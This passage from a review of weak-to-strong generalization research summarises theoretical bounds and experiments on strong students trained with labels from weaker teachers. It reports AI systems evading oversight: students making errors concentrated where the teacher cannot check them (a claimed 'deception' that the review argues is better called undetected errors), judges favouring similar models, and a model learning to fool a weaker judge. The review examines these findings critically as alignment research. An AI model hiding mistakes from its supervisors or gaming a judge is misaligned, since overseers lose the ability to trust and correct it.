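In most of the language-model experiments, the student chooses between answers and is trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit theorem to this case, but the extension requires an unusual form of training.

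One difficulty is that ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set. Averaging the probabilities from two of them usually gives a result that no single classifier of that kind could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of k classifiers on top of the strong model's representation. This leaves an extra error term that shrinks as k grows.

The other difficulty is that Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the misfit here, depends on which model comes first. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.37 and KL(student ‖ teacher) is 0.51. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the first, but the theorem requires the student to minimise the second, so the theorem does not cover the plain fine-tuning that Burns and colleagues used.

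Mulgund and Pabbaraju report that the gain matched the misfit on language and image datasets when they used their procedure with k of about 100. The gain is a reduction in cross-entropy, which a student can achieve without answering more questions correctly, just by being less confident in its wrong answers.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the conditions that the student's functions form a convex set and include the truth. They average over many possible training runs, in which both teacher and student could have turned out differently, and obtain

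student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual

The residual is zero if the student's answers match the average answers of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the teacher answers 8 or 14, equally often, depending on its training data. The teacher's average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. A student that always answers 11, the average of the two, would have a misfit of 9 and an error of 1. This student removes the error that varies between teachers but keeps the error they share. More labels from the same kind of teacher would not remove that shared error, much as Somerstep and colleagues argued about refinement.

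Xu and colleagues prove that, for one form of linear regression, the residual disappears when the student is large enough. In general, nobody can calculate the average teacher, but combining several teachers approximates it. This fits the small gain Sang and colleagues got from combining seven copies of GPT-2. The theory also implies that students do better when they make confident predictions, which may help explain why the confidence loss worked in 2023. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding reversed cross-entropy to the ordinary cross-entropy loss consistently improved the student.

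Other bounds cover ordinary fine-tuning but promise less. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the result for classification is

teacher's error − C·√misfit ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C·√misfit

where C is a positive constant and KL(teacher ‖ student) measures the misfit. The student can't be much better or much worse than its teacher unless they disagree. Training works by reducing this disagreement, so it also reduces the room for improvement. But the bound is symmetrical, and a large misfit leaves as much room for a loss as for a gain.

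Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. On yes-or-no questions, the student's calibration error can differ from the teacher's by at most √(1 − e^(−misfit)). A misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.10, so a student that mostly agrees with its teacher could still be much better or worse calibrated.

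They tested these ideas on GPT-2 and Pythia language models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to pick the less harmful of two answers. Students with larger teachers were more accurate. As the teacher grew, the student's calibration error fell and then rose, which the researchers attribute to a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and the misfit. The bounds allow the student to move in either direction, so they are consistent with these results but also with many others.

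### Correcting labels from similar examples

The misfit theorem doesn't use any information about which examples resemble each other. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this information to try to explain why students correct some of their teacher's wrong labels (pseudolabel correction) and why they do well on examples the teacher left unlabelled (coverage expansion). Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan are a separate group from Lang, Huang and Li, who ran the debate experiments.

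Their teacher is a very crude rule for sorting film reviews. A review is positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. Otherwise, the rule gives no label. Suppose the data include these reviews:

- "An incredible waste of two hours" (labelled positive, wrongly)
- "A horrible waste of two hours" (labelled negative)
- "A complete waste of two hours" (no label)

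A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by giving all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible", and it learns nothing else. If a student instead represents the three reviews as nearly the same, it has to give them all the same answer. If the training data contain many more reviews like the second than like the first, "negative" fits the labels best, so this student corrects the wrong label and also classifies the unlabelled review correctly.

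The theory requires wrongly labelled and unlabelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. The student must also give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, and fit the weak labels reasonably well. Under these conditions, a student that gets a wrongly labelled example wrong will usually get many of its correctly labelled neighbours wrong too, which training discourages.

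For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound for each class is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α · (1 − 3c/2)

α is the share of wrong labels, and c measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled examples connect. If c is 0.9, any large enough group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 45% of the wrongly labelled ones. With α = 0.10 and a disagreement of 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.08 + 0.10 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.045, less than half the teacher's. In this bound, unlike the misfit theorem, more disagreement weakens the guarantee.

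Lang and colleagues tested the theory on reviews from the film site IMDb, using a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. The student's errors are the worst of five training runs:

| True class | c | Rule's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
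| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many wrong labels on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones, where the connections were weaker and the rule made more mistakes. A tighter version of the bound correctly separated the two cases, with limits of 5% and 37%. In both classes, the student did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had not labelled.

Theory and experiment match well here, though on a small scale. The researchers needed correct labels to calculate the bound, and they could only estimate c by a rough search. Also, the teacher was a two-word rule, whose mistakes are easy to separate from the meaning of a review. A language model's mistakes may depend much more on meaning. If it mislabels a whole group of similar examples, their neighbours will have the same wrong label and the student will learn the mistake.

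### Learning a harder clue from an easier one

Even a student that corrects labels at first may lose the benefit if it trains too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed this with two small image-style networks. Each artificial example has two patches with clues to the right answer and one patch of noise. Some clues are easy and others are hard, just as a dog might be easier to recognise by its face than by its tail.

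The teacher is a linear network, which can't use the hard clues and has to guess when an example contains nothing else. The student has two layers and could in principle classify every example. It learns the hard clues from examples that contain both easy and hard ones. The teacher labels those examples correctly because of the easy clue, such as a dog's face, and the student learns that the hard clue, such as the tail, goes with the same label. The student can then recognise a dog from the tail alone.

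With plenty of data, the student's error falls to nearly zero while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's wrong labels. In the simulations, training it until it fitted every label raised its error back to about the teacher's level. This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in language models. With less data, the student fits all the teacher's labels, partly by memorising noise. Whether it still does well on new examples then depends on how much data it had.

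The theorem requires enough examples with both kinds of clue, so it would not apply to a subject whose hard cases have nothing in common with its easy ones. Oh and colleagues analyse networks far simpler than language models, so the match with the 2023 results suggests a shared cause but does not prove it.

### What pretraining contributes

The student in that analysis began with random weights, so pretraining isn't always necessary for a student to surpass its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that it is necessary for harder tasks. In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on a single direction v\* in a space with d dimensions:

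y = f(v\* · x)

Here x is the input and f is a curve with no overall linear or quadratic trend to guide learning. A random starting direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with v\*, where 1 would be a perfect match. With a number of examples proportional to the dimension d, training makes almost no progress from there, even with correct labels. The large model would do worse than a weak teacher that already had a rough estimate of v\*.

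In this theory, pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most. If that lies close enough to v\*, the student starts nearby and the weak labels can guide it. If e is the student's remaining distance from v\*, the pull towards v\* is at least

μ · e² − φ · e

where μ depends on the task and φ is the bias from the teacher's mistakes. The pull is certain to be positive only while e is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 2 and φ = 0.4, for example, the student is sure to improve until it is about 0.2 from the truth, after which the teacher's bias may stop it. It ends up better than its teacher only if the teacher is further away than that.

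The proof guarantees this only for students that start within 0.6° to 6.1° of the right direction, depending on f, but in simulations students that started as far as about 50° away could still succeed. The language-model evidence is more persuasive. Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of versions of Pythia and OLMo models saved during pretraining. Early versions failed to surpass their teachers and later ones succeeded, with a fairly distinct transition. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its activations. These results support the claim that pretraining matters, but not necessarily the proposed mechanism, because pretraining improves many abilities at once.

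*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a more detailed account of elicitation. For each of several tasks, pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature in a two-layer student down to a small group of s dimensions out of d, but has not determined the exact direction. A small teacher has learned the direction for one task. The student generates inputs mostly within the right group of dimensions, gets the teacher's scores for them and adjusts its own direction to match.

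The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to s^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on d, the dimension of the full space. If s is 100, s^1.5 is 1,000 whether d is ten thousand or a million. This makes precise the idea that weak labels only have to show a strong model which part of its knowledge to use.

However, the teacher's own error in the direction limits the accuracy that this theorem guarantees. The theorem shows that the student can learn the feature efficiently, but not that it can learn it better than the teacher. Awano and Suzuki emphasise that the student keeps its knowledge of other tasks, provided those tasks have more neurons than the one it is learning. In their analysis, ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores makes the student forget related tasks. But that comparison also replaces the student's own inputs with random ones from the whole space,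 so the benefit may come from the choice of inputs instead of the weak supervision.

Awano and Suzuki tested their theory only on synthetic data. The closest evidence from language models is the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, but it covered only the task the model was trained on, so it doesn't show whether weak supervision preserves a model's other abilities.

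## Tests in which weak supervision fails

The theorems about students that surpass their teachers assume a single training goal. In practice, developers train a model towards several goals at once, and these can conflict. For example, a model that refuses every risky request is less helpful.

### A second goal that pulls the other way

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where a student makes mistakes when a second goal competes with the weak labels. They were concerned that the student might behave well on questions its teacher understands and badly on the rest, where the teacher couldn't notice the mistakes. (Yang, Ma and Liu, who trained students on worked solutions, are a different group.)

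The main goal was harmlessness. Each example was a request with two answers, one of them less harmful. The weak teacher trained on 4,000 examples with correct labels and then labelled another 4,000 for the student. A third set of 4,000 was the test set. The first experiments used reward models built on GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

If M is the probability that a model gives to the less harmful answer being better, the three training conditions were:

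- No conflict: the student trains only on the weak labels, with the loss CE(M_student, M_teacher).
- Explicit conflict: whenever the student favours the harmful answer during training (M_student < 0.5), the loss gains the term 0.5 · CE(M_student, 0), which pushes it further towards that answer.
- Implicit conflict: the student trains on the weak labels and also on 4,000 human comparisons of which answer is more helpful.

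The explicit condition is artificial because researchers need the correct label to know when to push. The implicit condition is much closer to how companies train assistants.

Yang and colleagues counted a model as "knowing" a question if it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. They tested the teacher directly and tested the strong model using a copy trained on correct labels. They then listed the test questions that the student answered correctly without the conflict but wrongly with it. Their deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall on questions the strong model knows and the teacher doesn't. If the conflict causes 200 new mistakes and 80 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.4.

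All the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. The score rose as the student became more capable and fell as the teacher improved, with the other model held fixed. This pattern was the same with the threshold for knowledge set at 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85.

The pattern also appeared in preference optimization, where the student learns which answer the teacher preferred but not how confident the teacher was. These tests used DPO and SimPO, a variation of DPO that needs no copy of the original model for comparison. The largest student was Llama 3 70B. Each result comes from a single training run, so the overall trend is more reliable than any particular score. In the SimPO experiments, students taught by the two smallest GPT-2 models were less accurate than their teachers, and better teachers did not consistently produce students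 that surpassed them.

### Whether the students were deceiving anyone

Yang and colleagues count any score above zero as deception, because they think a student should never sacrifice accuracy on questions whose answers only it knows. But random mistakes would also give a positive score. If the student alone knew the answers to 30% of the questions it could get wrong, random mistakes would give a score of about 0.3.

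The researchers partly addressed this by checking whether the score rose only because stronger students can answer more questions that the teacher can't. With the largest GPT-2 as teacher, the score grew faster than the share of such questions, particularly under explicit conflict. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that when the teacher's labels are wrong or uncertain, a student trained on them often favors the right answer only narrowly, so any disturbance can change its answer. This fits one of the paper's examples, in which a user asks how to steal electricity and the model has to rate an answer about affordable energy above a list of methods. The GPT-2 teacher gave the better answer a probability of 0.43, and Mistral-7B trained on correct labels gave it 0.99. Mistral trained on weak labels alone gave it 0.53, so it was already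 close to changing its answer before adding the helpfulness data lowered the probability to 0.30.

Explicit conflict strengthens this effect, because the extra push begins only when the student is already wrong. Yang and colleagues expect a student to make hardly any training mistakes on questions that its teacher knows well. The push therefore falls mostly on questions that the teacher knows less well, even if the student has no information about what its teacher knows.

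"Undetected errors" would be a more accurate name than "deception" for what the experiments measured. Deception would normally require the student to represent what the teacher knows and to make mistakes outside that knowledge because they would go unnoticed. The experiments don't look for such a representation, and nothing in the training rewards the student for hiding a mistake.

The researchers are more careful about a related test with no conflicting goal. They compared students trained on weak labels with models trained on correct ones, and again found more mistakes of this kind as the gap in ability grew. They acknowledge that this could simply be because a stronger student knows the answers to more of the wrongly labelled questions.

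Whatever the cause, a supervisor that checks only the questions it understands would miss at least 40% of the new mistakes if the score were 0.4, and more as the student improved.

### Attempts to prevent these errors

The researchers tried to fix this by training the student only on correct, confident labels. This didn't reliably lower the score, even though they used the correct answers to select the labels. They suggest that the student may infer what the teacher knows from the examples it receives. But removing the other examples also leaves the student with no guidance about harmlessness on the kind of question they covered, so the helpfulness data may have more influence there. Giving less weight to uncertain labels also brought little improvement.

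Bootstrapping, in which the weak teacher trained an intermediate model that then labelled examples for Mistral-7B, worked better than direct supervision. All the intermediate models that Yang and colleagues tried lowered the deception score, and accuracy also improved. They attribute this to the intermediate model's knowledge covering some questions that the original teacher's didn't. A considerable share of the new mistakes were still on questions outside the original teacher's knowledge. The conflicting goal also appeared only in the last step, so the test doesn't show what happens when every model in the chain is trained with two goals.

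### Teachers and students that make the same mistakes

Errors can go undetected on questions that only the student knows the answer to, but the student can also improve on its teacher on those questions. There is less room for improvement if the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much shared mistakes reduce this improvement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

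Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they instead agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ is 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes and 0 if their mistakes overlap only by chance. The full version of κ uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

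Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiment, using the confidence loss. The teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. They calculated κ between the teacher and the student before training the student, whereas the misfit in the theorem by Charikar and colleagues can be calculated only after training.

The more similar the student's mistakes were to its teacher's, the less it gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. But a student that starts far behind its teacher has more to gain and is also likely to give different answers. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation shrank to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains (0.35²). Goel and colleagues note that they haven't established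 causation, because nobody knows how to make a model's mistakes less similar to another's without harming its abilities.

These are the average accuracies over all 180 training runs:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak teacher | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on correct labels (strong ceiling) | 86.3 |
| Questions that either the teacher or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2 |

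The last row shows that the teachers knew some answers that the ceiling models didn't. Goel and colleagues argue that students can learn this knowledge as well as draw on their own. The trained students answered 71.9% of questions correctly when the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, and 42.2% when the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong. The researchers attribute the first result to elicitation and the second entirely to knowledge from the teacher.

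The second conclusion is too strong, because these were yes-or-no questions and the same strong model, if trained again, would get some of them right by chance. A useful control would be to train the ceiling model several times on correct labels and count how often its answers change between runs.

The paper also reports that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two broad benchmarks, κ was higher among the more accurate models. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

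Similarity also affects models used as judges. When Qwen2.5-72B marked written answers without an answer key, it judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A supervisor with this bias would tend to approve the mistakes it shares with the student.

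### When the data change

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher's and student's training data come from the same source. A human supervisor, however, may have to judge cases that differ from the ones they learned from. Jeon and colleagues (2025) worked on improving weak supervision when the data differ in this way, and Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied one kind of difference in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

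A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but doesn't determine the right answer. If most pictures of cows show pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. The minority group is the pictures that don't fit this pattern, such as a cow in a desert.

Liu, Dong and Lei (who are not the group behind proxy tuning) analysed models that predict a number from a fixed representation. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's training data, b the share in the student's and t the share in the test. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the teacher's. Their errors are then proportional to

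teacher: p + s · (t − a)²

student: 1 + s · (b − a)²

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the teacher uses, and s measures how different the two groups look to the teacher. Suppose p is 3, s is 40, the test is balanced (t = 0.5) and 40% of the teacher's data came from the minority group. The teacher's error is 3 + 40 × 0.01 = 3.4. If the student's data have the same 40% share, its error is 1. If their minority share is 10%, its error is 1 + 40 × 0.09 = 4.6, and the student does worse than its teacher. More weak labels with the same 10% share would not help.

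The teacher's labels are most reliable, on average, for the mixture of examples it trained on. When the student trains on a different mixture, the teacher's background-related mistakes no longer cancel out.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, which linked birds, animals or other objects to their backgrounds, or people's ages to their gender. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only the final layer. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the student's data increased the student's advantage over the teacher. When the teacher's data were imbalanced, that advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Balancing the student's data can therefore make the student worse if the teacher is biased.

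Their remedy trains the student once, keeps the examples on which it is most confident and trains it again with a gentler loss:

L = (1 − p_w^q) / q

p_w is the student's probability for the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives a weak label a probability of 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy assigns a penalty of 4.6. With q = 0.5, the penalty is (1 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.8, so the student is under less pressure to accept labels it finds implausible.

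The second round of training improved accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and imbalance. The average relative improvement over ordinary weak-label training ranged from 4.3% to 11.7%, depending on the dataset. On the bird pictures, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21%. Using all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and returning to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

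It isn't clear that this would carry over to language models. Burns and colleagues tried the same loss in 2023 and found no improvement, although they didn't combine it with this way of selecting examples. When the teacher is biased and the student's data are balanced, the selection also works partly by removing minority examples, which makes the student's data more like the teacher's. Changes to the model, like changes to the data, can cause trouble, as Anthropic's inconclusive trial with Claude Sonnet 4 showed.

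### Errors that a student can learn

The usual experiments also depend on the kind of mistakes that small language models make. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested teachers whose mistakes were deliberately easy to copy. The teacher and student were both simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features in the representation, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce all of the teacher's answers.

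These students barely improved on their teachers. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned many of the teachers' mistakes. When the researchers added random errors to one such teacher's labels, the student filtered out those errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was roughly as accurate as the teacher had been before the random errors were added.

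Another test used sets of labels with the same accuracy but with errors on different questions, such as the longest, the shortest or those the strong ceiling model answered most confidently. Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

A human supervisor is also likely to err systematically, getting easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Burns and colleagues tested a favourable version of this in chess by fine-tuning models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. The maximum puzzle rating in training ranged from 800 to 1300 across runs, and the hard test puzzles were rated 2000 or higher. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse, although their average over all puzzles improved.

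### What the student brings to the experiment

Weak supervision also fails if the student hasn't learned enough in pretraining, as Yao and colleagues found with early versions of Pythia and OLMo. Researchers pay less attention to the opposite case, in which the student is already better than its teacher. They usually train the teacher on correct labels and start with an untuned student, so the "weak" model is often ahead at first. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the weak model was ahead by 4.1 points on average.

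People supervising a superhuman model would be less capable than the model from the start. Training a model to imitate a less capable supervisor can make it worse, as happened with some of the chess models in 2023 and with the 7B reasoning model that Feng and colleagues trained.

### The original list of differences, and the replies

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiments and human supervision of superhuman models: future models may copy their supervisors' mistakes more easily, and may have abilities that never appeared in human writing. They added that future models might also learn in new ways that nobody can yet reproduce.

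Goel and colleagues give a further reason to take the first difference seriously. They cite earlier research in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If the same is true of language models, a human supervisor and a strong model will have fewer differences for training to exploit.

The AlexNet experiment only partly addresses the second difference, because it provides little evidence about abilities that a model acquires through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues also suspect that familiar test questions inflate the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning. If so, results that depended mostly on a few examples in the prompt are an especially uncertain guide to future models.

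Burns and colleagues proposed checking the whole analogy by having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models. Among the experiments described here, the closest equivalent is the use of hurried workers to label data for Ye and colleagues, but those workers could usually recognise the better answer. Burns and colleagues also asked whether a weakly supervised reward model would remain reliable if another model trained against it. Kenton and colleagues later ran a related test with a fixed weaker judge and found that, without a critic, the model being trained learned to fool the judge.
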